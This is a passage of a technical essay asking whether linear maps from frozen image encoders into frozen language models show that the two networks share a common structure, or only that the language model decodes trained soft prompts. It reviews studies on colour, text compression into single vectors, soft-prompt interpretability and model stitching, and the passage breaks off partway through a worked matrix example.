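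*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that different kinds of data lead to similar structure, but rejects the claim about reality, arguing that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. The projection argument doesn't depend on that claim, since it only requires the two spaces to resemble each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more damaging criticism, citing *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to suggest that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation.

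### Colours and directions in text-only models

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have already mapped how people see it. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021) used CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They calculated the average CIELAB position for each of the 18 most common names in a survey where 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They then extracted vectors for the same words from the text-only models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

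The team calculated how similar every pair of colours was in each space, then compared the results by rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. When the team placed the colour words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.24 and 0.23. These correlations are weak but statistically significant, and they disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. FastText, a simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, also reached 0.23, so fairly simple statistics of text seem to provide much of this structure. Colour words that occur mainly in set phrases, like "Red Army", matched less well.

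A second test produced higher numbers but is weaker evidence. Abdou and colleagues trained linear maps from word vectors to the chips' CIELAB positions. On held-out chips, the best map explained 78 percentage points more of the variation than maps trained on shuffled colours. But they represented each chip as the average of its names' vectors, weighted by how many people used each name. Eighteen arbitrary vectors would also preserve those proportions, and a linear map could estimate a chip's colour from the proportions alone. Shuffling the colours breaks the link between names and colours, so the comparison doesn't rule this out. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points.

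Huh and colleagues repeated the colour comparison using small photographs. They recorded which colours occur together and recovered roughly the same layout as from text. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) provides evidence beyond colour. Its researchers collected similarity judgments from GPT models on six sets of sensory data and treated them as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains. One of the models, GPT-4, had also learned from images, so its results don't count towards that bound.

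Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model could work out new concepts from a few related ones. They wrote small worlds as text, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner, labelled "northeast". The prompt contained worlds for some directions, such as north and east, and the model then had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, they paired 367 names with their red, green and blue values. The models learned only from the examples in the prompt, and their weights did not change.

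A model could have memorised such pairs from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If "north" now labels east, "south" has to label west, a pairing the model is unlikely to have memorised. In another control, they assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations between them. The table gives the percentage of first answers from GPT-3, the largest model, that were correct for concepts absent from the prompt.

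| Concepts | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random names | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

Rotation made almost no difference and random naming made a large one, as one would expect if GPT-3 used the relations between concepts. The scores were still low, and the scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, did no better than guessing on the two kinds of direction. Patel and Pavlick also doubt that numbers written as text could capture anything as complex as the output of an image encoder.

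### Which texts prepare a model for pictures

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained more than a hundred language models from scratch on controlled mixtures of text, then connected each to an image encoder. Most of the models had 3 billion weights and learned from 30 billion tokens. Text about how things look helped, but only up to a point. When reasoning text such as code, mathematics and science made up 60 per cent of the mixture, raising the share of visual text from 5 to 15 per cent lifted the average score on 16 visual benchmarks from 31.9 to 32.7, but at 30 per cent the score fell to 31.6. These differences are small, and every run used the same random seed, so some may be noise. Reasoning text helped more, and adding it kept improving results until it made up about 75 per cent of the mixture.

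Across 105 of these models, the ability to recognise things in an image and the ability to reason about it varied almost independently. Training on more reasoning text improved visual reasoning with all three image encoders tested, two of which had learned from images alone. Recognition depended more on the choice of encoder and on later training with images.

Training on code and mathematics may help because it makes a language model better at processing any structured input, without teaching it what dogs look like. This explanation fits the benefit at least as well as the Platonic hypothesis, which Han and colleagues think their results support. They also trained the language models on pictures and questions after connecting them to an image encoder, so the results don't show what a frozen model could do.

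In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) changed only the prompt. They gave Qwen3, a text-only language model, 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and had it continue each one for 128 tokens, sometimes after telling it to imagine seeing the scene. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each continuation and checked whether captions with neighbouring vectors belonged to pictures that were also neighbours in DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. Telling Qwen3 to "see" increased the overlap between the two sets of neighbours, while telling it to "hear" reduced that overlap and increased the overlap with a sound encoder.

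For example, the model by default responded to the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" by writing about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. When instructed to see the dish, it wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other foods. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the overlap, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction also helped a Qwen3 model answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, raising accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent.

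Text can teach a model a good deal about how things look. But the cue worked only when the model wrote a continuation. When Wang and colleagues took vectors from the caption alone, adding a cue lowered the overlap. Their result therefore shows what a model can work out while generating text, but gives little evidence about how the embedding space that receives the projected image vectors is arranged.

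### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two stranded people. It can keep up small talk, but it can't help build a coconut catapult, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object.

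Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments closely resembles LiMBeR's setup. A language model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. Without that link, they argue, it couldn't determine how many dogs in a picture are jumping. BEIT and GPT-J together had roughly this training, and the captions used to train the projection then linked words to pictures. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some meaning, so LiMBeR doesn't refute them.

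The disagreement is about how much information the link between images and language has to supply. Bender and Koller grant that neural networks capture which words are similar in meaning, but call this only a weak reflection of meaning. On the shared-structure view, these similarities are most of what a model needs to describe pictures, and captions only have to show how the image space is rotated relative to the language space. Bender and Koller see a similar challenge in machine translation learned without any translated sentences. They write that if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who shares their position could likewise argue that accurate captioning doesn't require understanding.

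### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux put a problem to the philosopher John Locke. Suppose a man born blind can tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gains his sight. Could he tell which is which by looking alone? Both men thought he could not, because he would have no experience of how the shapes he had felt would look.

Huh and colleagues agree that the newly sighted man in Molyneux's problem would at first fail to match what he saw to what he had felt, but predict that he could do so easily after some visual experience. The best-known experiment fits that prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Held and colleagues reported in 2011 on five people who had been blind from birth until cataract surgery. At first they did barely better than chance when matching by sight what they had touched, but three succeeded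 when retested a few days later. Their brains may have learned the connection between sight and touch quickly, or experience may have uncovered a connection that already existed. Critics also question how well the patients could see at first.

A projection raises the same ambiguity. GPT-J can't use BEIT's vectors before the projection is trained, which is consistent with the shared-structure view. It can use them afterwards, but the training may have either exploited an existing match or built a connection from scratch. Fast learning would suggest a match, but LiMBeR's projection needed about 30 million presentations of captioned pictures, which doesn't seem fast.

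A better test would teach the newly sighted man how the cube and the sphere look and then show him a pyramid. If he could name it, he must have used the relations between the shapes. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 this way when they left south and west out of the prompt. LiMBeR's test pictures were new, but they mostly showed things that had presumably appeared in many training captions, such as dogs, buses and beaches. Success with new pictures of familiar things supports claim 2. Claim 3 also predicts that a map trained without any pictures of wolves would still put them roughly where the language model can name them.

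### The nonlinear layers after the map

The argument is weakest where it infers claim 3 from the simplicity of the map. The matrix is only the first stage of the translation. The system's output is $F(Wv + b)$, where $F$ is GPT-J's nonlinear layers, and training adjusts $W$ to suit $F$.

Suppose the encoder places wolves close to dogs while the language model's input space places them far apart. A linear map could still send the two kinds of picture to slightly different points, and the language model's later layers could amplify that small difference into two different words. The captions would be correct even though the two spaces were arranged differently. Abdou and colleagues' rank correlations avoid this problem because they compare two spaces directly, but they cover only 18 colours. Patel and Pavlick's experiment does not avoid it, because all of GPT-3's layers processed the examples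 before the model produced an answer.

Defenders of the view can reply that GPT-J's layers were frozen before the model received any images. The layers could not adapt to BEIT, so they process image vectors with operations learned from text. By this reasoning, the layers are part of the language model whose structure is in question, and the matrix is still the only translator.

The reply rules out the possibility that the layers learned to interpret pictures, as they may have in systems that also train the language model. It also shows that training on text produced layers that can turn visual distinctions into suitable words. But frozen layers need not already match the encoder. GPT-J learned many operations from text, and training may be able to find a $W$ that uses some of them for almost any well-separated inputs. Han and colleagues cite work in which layers from text-trained models did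 well as parts of image classifiers, and suggest that such layers perform general-purpose computation. If so, GPT-J's layers could process pictures well without arranging dogs, wolves and buses as the encoder does.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need an encoder that distinguishes kinds of object as well as BEIT does but scrambles the relations between them, so that dogs are next to buses and far from wolves. If a linear map from that encoder led to equally good captions, the relations between concepts would not explain why the projection works. LiMBeR's random encoders can't serve as this control because their vectors lack BEIT's learned relations and also separate kinds of object poorly.

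## The case that the language model is decoding soft prompts

If the soft-prompt view is right, an encoder that scrambled the relations between concepts should work about as well as BEIT, as long as it separated kinds of object equally well. No single paper argues for the whole view. The evidence comes from research on prompt tuning, text compression and steering small networks, and most of that research didn't involve images.

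### What the captioning loss leaves open

The captioning loss measures only how well an image prompt predicts the words that follow, so many different prompts may do equally well. For a caption $y$, let $S(y)$ be the set of image prompts for which the frozen model's loss on $y$ is below some small threshold. Training moves the projection's output towards $S(y)$ without favouring any point in the set. What we can infer from a good caption therefore depends on the shape of $S(y)$. If $S(y)$ were a small neighbourhood around the caption's own words, a working projection would have to produce something like the model's representations of those words. If $S(y)$ is large and scattered, we can infer only that the projection's output is somewhere in it.

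### How much text one vector can encode

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a frozen language model can recover from a single input vector. They placed a trainable vector before a passage and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps so that the model would predict each token from the vector and the preceding tokens. The loss is the same as in captioning, but the vector is trained directly instead of being computed from an image. They counted a length as recoverable if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, they could recover up to 1,568 tokens, or several pages of a book.

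Some of those tokens would have been easy to guess, since English is partly predictable. Kuratov and colleagues removed that help by using random words from a list of 100,000, and Llama-3.1-8B still recovered 792 tokens. Memorised text doesn't explain the result either, because fan fiction published after the models' release worked as well as old books. The vector removed a similar total amount of uncertainty for books and random words (4,866 and 4,541 on the same scale). A vector thus seems to carry a roughly fixed amount of information, which covers more tokens when the text is predictable.

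There is also a theoretical ceiling. If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the number of arbitrary tokens $L$ that it can specify satisfies

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each and whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 3,860 tokens. On books, the model with the trained vector predicted about 1,094 more tokens correctly than it would have without it, or 28 per cent of the limit.

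In these tests the model also received the correct earlier tokens, which might partly explain the results. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the text from the input. They trained two vectors, fed the model one copy of the first and many copies of the second, and read the whole passage from a single pass. The table gives the longest text, in tokens, that each model recovered under the two methods.

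| Model | One vector, token by token: books | One vector, token by token: random words | Two vectors, single pass: books | Two vectors, single pass: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 128 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 128 | 90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 362 | 256 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 512 | 362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 724 | 512 |

The single-pass method failed even on two-token texts when it used copies of only one vector. With two vectors, one could be the same for 256 different texts, as long as Mezentsev and Oseledets restarted the training several times and kept the best result. So one vector can prepare the model to decode while the other carries the content. The constant $b$ in a projection could prepare the model in a similar way.

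Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B take input vectors of the same size, but the Llama model recovered about three times as much text from one vector. This matters for the soft-prompt view because it shows that how much text can be decoded from a trained vector depends on the language model as well as the vector's size. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's training on text affects how much of a vector's capacity the model can use.

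Failure to find a suitable vector is weak evidence that none exists. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, used nearly the same method with up to 3,000 training steps and different learning rates. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 of their English and Spanish passages exactly. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced only one of 20 passages that averaged 213 tokens, although Kuratov and colleagues had recovered 512 tokens with the same model. The same caution applies to low captioning scores.

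None of these studies tested GPT-J. The closest comparison is probably the Pythia models, which also come from EleutherAI. The largest one tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, recovered 128 tokens from one vector, far more than a caption of a dozen words needs. Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, with Llama-3.2-1B recovering 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. BEIT supplies 196 vectors, so an image prompt has room for many captions of that length.

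### Many different vectors for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same 64-token passage, each from a different random start, using a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Almost no pair for the same passage scored above 0.8, and many pairs were no more alike than vectors for different passages. The model made errors somewhere along every straight line they examined between two working vectors.

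Mezentsev and Oseledets found that the vectors from their single-pass method were more clearly grouped by text, with vectors for the same text almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. Points on a straight line between two vectors for the same text again failed to reconstruct it, but points on slightly curved paths, at most 1.2 times as long, reconstructed it accurately. This gives them hope that a trained encoder could produce such vectors directly.

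Both results suggest that $S(y)$ is large, at least when $y$ is a passage of text. A working vector's position depends partly on where training started, so the position alone is weak evidence of how the model represents the content.

But the broken lines are also a problem for the soft-prompt view. A linear projection maps the midpoint between two pictures' encoder vectors to the midpoint between their image prompts, and it maps the cloud of dog pictures in the encoder's space to another cloud. For most of the prompts in that cloud to produce the word "dog", the language model has to respond suitably throughout a region, not just at a few isolated points. Such regions may well exist for nouns, because raising the probability of one noun is far easier than recovering 64 tokens exactly. But experiments with vectors fitted to single passages do not establish that they do.

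### Soft prompts without a readable meaning

The words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors do not reliably reveal what the prompt does, though one might expect them to if it worked by standing in for words. Lester and colleagues found clusters of related words near their trained vectors, but no readable instruction. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that replacing each trained vector with its nearest token gives gibberish, which loses all the improvement when used as a prompt. A soft prompt can even perform one task well while its nearest words spell out an unrelated or contradictory text, and the loss of accuracy is smaller in larger models.

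A soft prompt may need very little content to be useful. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Patel and colleagues' best soft prompt raised a small model's accuracy from 38 to 62 per cent. The figures add up to 100, as would be expected if the prompt had simply switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". A large gain from a trained prompt therefore need not involve any understanding of the questions.

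Nonsense among the nearest words doesn't prove that a prompt is meaningless, though. Bailey et al. (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language, and they warn that comparing soft prompts directly with words may mislead. When a vector is far from all words, the nearest word may tell us very little about it.

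Even prompts made of real tokens can be unreadable to people and still carry usable content. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for garbled strings that made a model respond as it would to an ordinary instruction. For "Describe the star formation process", the garbled version reproduced the model's responses more closely than a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4 did. Many of these strings also worked on other models. Of 100 found with the model Vicuna, 75 drew responses from Gemini Pro that received the top mark for answering the original instruction. Strings that only Vicuna could interpret would not transfer so well. Some of the strings contained key words from the instruction, such as "stars", which may explain part of the transfer.

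In two tests in 2026, researchers asked language models what their soft prompts meant. The first, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), trained a soft prompt of four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B respond as if it had read "Be concise." The prompt closed 97 per cent of the gap between the model's ordinary output probabilities and those it gave under the real instruction. The words nearest to the vectors included "London" and a Korean word for "became". When asked to explain the prompt, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite". A similar prompt for replying in Spanish made the model explain it in Spanish, so the prompt was also affecting the model's description of it.

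When training placed the vectors inside phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___", the new prompt closed 99 per cent of the gap, and the model's explanation of it became "Be concise."

The same test used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma's internal vectors. This is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features, many of which people can describe in words. At a middle layer, the written instruction activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt shared only 5 of them, mostly detectors of anomalies and noise, while the one trained inside phrases shared 36, including features for brevity and summaries. This is perhaps the clearest support for separating claim 2 from claim 4, since the two soft prompts produced almost the same behaviour but differed in how far they activated the features the model uses for text. However, the study was small and covered one model, with only two targets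 taken from written instructions.

In the second test, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained ten vectors to make a frozen model add or multiply the numbers that followed. With these prompts, the model answered 86 to 100 per cent of new problems correctly. When asked about the vectors on their own, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. Across four versions of the task, the nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol.

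When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, the model often described the task correctly. But it may have been describing the calculation the vectors had triggered rather than reading an instruction in them. With the prompt for adding single digits, the model answered correctly 96 per cent of the time, yet it most often misdescribed the prompt as a request to continue a sequence.

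In the same study, the nearest words were sometimes useful. In object detection, replacing the trained vectors with their nearest text tokens preserved about a third of the improvement on six of eight image collections. But each vector had started training at the position of a space character and stayed fairly close to it, so nearness to a token partly reflects the starting point.

### Other inputs and cases that fail

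If language models can decode almost any orderly input, the method should work for things other than photographs. Iskandar and colleagues succeeded with three-dimensional objects, though people write about shapes too. Coin flips are a more extreme test, because a network can be trained on them without language or anything visible.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to predict sequences of coin flips in which the coin's bias varied at random. They then froze each network and placed six trained vectors before the sequence. These vectors made the predictions essentially optimal for a single coin that came up heads 20 per cent of the time. No real sequence of six flips worked as well, so vectors outside the vocabulary could steer the network in ways that ordinary inputs could not.

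Their most surprising control used networks with random weights. Soft prompts made an untrained transformer predict quite well, both for coins with random biases and for a mixture of two coins, but its performance worsened rapidly on sequences longer than those used to train the prompt. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Some feature of the transformer's design apparently makes it easy to steer even before training.

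That control shows that making a frozen network perform a task with an input vector is weaker evidence that the network already had suitable representations. But predicting one of two symbols is far simpler than writing English, and an untrained language model has no vocabulary or grammar for a projection to use. LiMBeR's controls randomised the image encoder but not GPT-J. Training a projection into a randomised language model would show how much the text training contributes, though the captions would presumably be poor.

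Soft prompts can also fail in predictable ways. Genewein and colleagues could not find a soft prompt that made their trained networks predict optimally for a mixture of two coins, one with a 20 per cent and one with an 80 per cent chance of heads. Lengthening the prompt from 6 to 25 vectors did not solve the problem, but changing the weights did. They attribute this to the prompt acting like evidence about which coin is in use. More evidence normally moves the network's predictions towards a single bias, while this task requires predictions that allow for both.

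A more general limit comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. Consider one attention layer and a single prompt vector placed before some text. If the vector receives a share $a$ of the attention at some position in the text, the layer's output there is

$$o' = a\,u + (1-a)\,o$$

where $u$ is the prompt vector's contribution and $o$ is what the layer would have produced from the same text without it. The prompt adds something in the direction $u$ and scales down the rest, but it can't make the layer attend more to one word of the text relative to another. Petrov et al. (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude from this kind of analysis that soft prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but cannot teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention.

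In the detection study's test on medical images, soft prompts trained on ten labelled examples scored 0.0 out of 100, while a specialised detector trained on the same number scored 35.3. Changing the language model's weights raised the best score only to 1.0, so the researchers conclude that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. They also tried to steer a robot controlled by a frozen system that combines a vision-language model with a separate module for producing movements. With a prompt at the language model's input, the robot moved objects into a cabinet in 1.7 per cent of trials, compared with 5.0 per cent without a prompt. Adding vectors at the movement module's input raised the success rate to 23.3 per cent.

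These limits narrow the soft-prompt view, since the right input can't make a frozen model do just anything. GPT-J learned from text how to name a dog and describe a beach, so a soft prompt could plausibly get it to caption images. BEIT's poor results on counting questions might partly reflect the same limits, but the very long prompts in that experiment make it hard to tell.

### One vector per text and one matrix for every image

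Kuratov and colleagues fitted a new memory vector to each text, whereas Merullo and colleagues trained a single projection in LiMBeR and used it for every picture, including pictures that were not in its training data.

The projection has far too few weights to store a separate code for each training picture. A BEIT image prompt consists of 196 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 803,000 numbers. Setting them freely for each of the 3 million training pictures would mean adjusting 2.4 trillion numbers. The projection has 4.2 million weights, or about 1.4 per picture.

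Text compression suggests that this restriction greatly reduces how much text a vector can hold. Kuratov and colleagues note that systems with a trained encoder, which converts any text into vectors without fitting them one by one, typically compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. Fitting a vector to one text allows more than a hundred times as many. So although some vector makes Llama reproduce a particular chapter, a simple rule may not be able to find such vectors for chapters in general.

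Memory vectors also seem less versatile than image prompts. Sastre and Rosá could not get their models to do anything with the stored text except reproduce it, at least without further training. LiMBeR's projection was trained only on captions, but with CLIP as the image encoder it also greatly improved GPT-J's answers to questions about which animal a picture showed. An image prompt that merely triggered a memorised caption would be unlikely to help with such questions.

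A defender of the soft-prompt view can accept all of this. Captions need only the gist of a picture, so the ten-token limit on exact compression is less relevant than it seems. A simple construction also shows that a single matrix can work for new pictures even if the ways the two models relate concepts don't match at all.

Suppose that captions mention $K$ concepts, and that for each concept $k$ there is a weighted sum $u_k \cdot v$ of the encoder's numbers that is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Suppose also that for each concept there is a soft vector $s_k$ that makes the language model more likely to use the right word. Then set

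$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k u_k^{\top}$$

For a picture with vector $v$, the projection gives

$$Wv = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_k \cdot v)\, s_k$$

which is roughly the sum of the soft vectors for the concepts in the picture. A picture of a dog on a beach produces something close to $s_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{beach}}$. The matrix works on new pictures for the same reason that a linear probe does, because the encoder's vectors vary with content in a consistent way. It also lets the model answer "What animal is this?", since $s_{\text{dog}}$ favours the word "dog" in more than one context.

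The construction does not require $s_{\text{wolf}}$ to be near $s_{\text{dog}}$. If the weighted sums $u_k \cdot v$ are independent of one another, training could place the soft vectors anywhere in embedding space that the language model can decode. The encoder has to separate the concepts that captions name, but the relations between those concepts can differ completely in the two models.

The construction needs soft vectors that still work when the projection adds them together or weakens them. The errors at points between Kuratov and colleagues' memory vectors show that this is not guaranteed. Separate patches make it easier, because one patch can carry mostly "dog" and another mostly "beach". NF-ResNet50 turns a whole picture into two input vectors, so each probably has to combine several concepts. Its captions suggest that GPT-J can decode some combinations, but they don't show whether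 those combinations resemble GPT-J's representations of text.

Captions also name many more things than the 1,024 numbers in a BEIT vector, so the encoder's vectors for those things can't all be linearly independent. If the encoder represents a wolf as partly dog and partly fox, a linear projection gives the language model the same mixture of the soft vectors for dog and fox. The model must then decode that mixture as "wolf". Either the model's own arrangement of concepts already makes this likely, or training has to choose the two soft vectors so that their mixture decodes correctly. The second option becomes harder as the number of concepts grows, and it could name an animal that never appeared in the training captions only by luck.

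## Whether a working connection proves that two networks are similar

Researchers were joining frozen image classifiers through small trained layers years before LiMBeR did the same with an image encoder and GPT-J. They call this stitching, and many treat a successful join as evidence that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Classifiers are easier to experiment on because researchers can choose what each one learns. The captioning work lacks a control that uses vectors which separate kinds of thing but carry none of the usual relations between those kinds, and some stitching experiments come close to providing one.

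### Stitching as a measure of similarity

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They used a trained linear layer to connect the early layers of one classifier, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. On its own, their receiver, AlexNet, misclassified 43 per cent of ImageNet pictures. When they replaced its first two convolutional layers with those of a network trained to recognise scenes, the error rose only to 47 per cent. Replacing all five convolutional layers raised it to 65 per cent. Without the trained linear layer the error was above 99 per cent, since two separately trained networks do not store the same feature in the same place. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent", and that deeper ones are more specialised.

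Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Their stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network, with the best linear layer they can train, minus the error of the receiver alone. The early layers of networks trained on ImageNet without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, at any depth, with a penalty of at most about 5 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for their "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

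The reasoning is that a linear layer is too simple to do the task itself and the receiver's frozen layers are fitted to the vectors that its own early layers produce, so if the stitched network works, the linear layer must have turned the sender's vectors into something like those. To check that the linear layer wasn't solving the task, Bansal and colleagues also stitched from an untrained network and found a large loss in performance, especially at later layers. LiMBeR's random encoders are the same kind of control and have the same weakness, which is that an untrained network usually lacks both learned relations and well-separated classes.

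A working stitch shows that the receiving network can use the vectors, but not that they resemble its own. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) call the first functional similarity and the second representational similarity, and they showed that the first can stay high while the second falls. They stitched a network to itself through a linear layer that initially left the vectors unchanged, then trained the layer to make its output less like the original while keeping accuracy high. They measured the likeness by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how alike each pair of pictures is in the two sets of vectors. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. By comparison, stitched pairs of separately trained networks of the same type have an average CKA of 0.92.

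### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tested whether stitching could identify matching layers. They trained 16 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and stitched every layer block of each network into every block of the others. A layer fitted not only the one or two positions they expected, at about its own relative depth in the receiver, but also nearly every earlier position. Vectors from near the end of one network could enter another near its start, pass through most of its layers, and still be classified correctly.

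One explanation is that late layers keep most of the picture's detail. Another is that they keep little except the class, which is all the stitch has to pass on. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the stitch may be "hacking" the receiver with vectors unlike any it normally processes. They compared the stitch's output with the vectors the receiver would have computed for the same picture. The difference was usually larger than for a stitch trained to imitate those vectors, but not by enough to draw a conclusion.

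### Colours, noise and birdsong

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which the sender could not have had the information that the receiver had learned to use. They trained a sender on plain patches of ten colours and a receiver on grey handwritten digits. They then assigned each colour to a digit class and trained the stitch between the two networks on colour patches alone. The receiver on its own classified digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy. When stitched to the colour sender, it sorted colour patches into their assigned digit classes with 100 per cent accuracy at all five positions where they tried the stitch.

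Those two percentages come from different tests, and ten flat colours are easier to tell apart than handwritten digits, so the one-point difference isn't meaningful. The important result is that layers trained only on the shapes of grey digits could sort colours. An untrained sender also reached 100 per cent, because ten colours stay well separated even after passing through random weights.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender's output with synthetic vectors, made without any pictures or network. They picked ten random points in the receiver's input space at the stitch, one per class, and added noise to make 6,000 training vectors around each. A linear stitch from these clusters to a digit classifier lost no accuracy compared with the classifier on its own. When the researchers made each cluster wider, accuracy at one position fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent, which fits their explanation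 that a stitch works when the sender's classes are well separated.

They repeated the test on larger networks. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the stitched network classified correctly for each position where the stitch fed into the receiver.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
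| 1,000 noise clusters into an ImageNet classifier | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into a birdsong classifier | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Repainted pictures into an ImageNet classifier | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong result is less impressive than it sounds. The stitched network beat the birdsong classifier's own score only when the stitch fed into the final layer, which is itself linear. A linear stitch followed by a linear layer is a linear classifier, so this case amounts to a linear probe on the ImageNet network. The noise result is stronger because clusters that entered at the third block still had to pass through several nonlinear blocks.

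The last row shows that some stitches fail. The sender in that row was trained on ImageNet images repainted so that texture no longer indicated the class, and it was not very accurate even on those images. Smith and colleagues think that its classes were too poorly separated, but they also note that a failed stitch may only mean that training did not find a good linear map.

Huh and colleagues cite successful stitching in support of the Platonic hypothesis. Smith and colleagues reply that it is hard to imagine what view of reality an ImageNet classifier, a birdsong classifier and random noise could share. They accept that networks may be converging, but think the evidence has to come from something other than stitching.

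### Sending any cluster to any target

A little algebra shows why tight clusters are enough. Suppose an encoder gives $K$ kinds of thing the average vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and the language model produces the right words when it gets the input vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$. Put the averages side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and the targets as the columns of $T$. If no column of $C$ is a weighted sum of the others, the pseudoinverse

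$$C^{+} = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

satisfies $C^{+}C = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The projection $W = TC^{+}$ then gives

$$WC = TC^{+}C = T$$

so it sends every average exactly to its target. Nothing in the derivation requires the targets to be arranged like the averages.

Take an encoder with three numbers per picture and a language model with two numbers per input vector. The average dog is $(4,1,0)$, the average wolf $(4,0,0)$ and the average car $(0,0,4)$, so dogs and wolves are 1 unit apart and cars are more than 5 units from both. The input vectors that produce the words "dog", "wolf" and "car" are $(4,1)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, a similar arrangement. With the columns in the order dog, wolf, car,

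$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct targets and the projection that reaches them are

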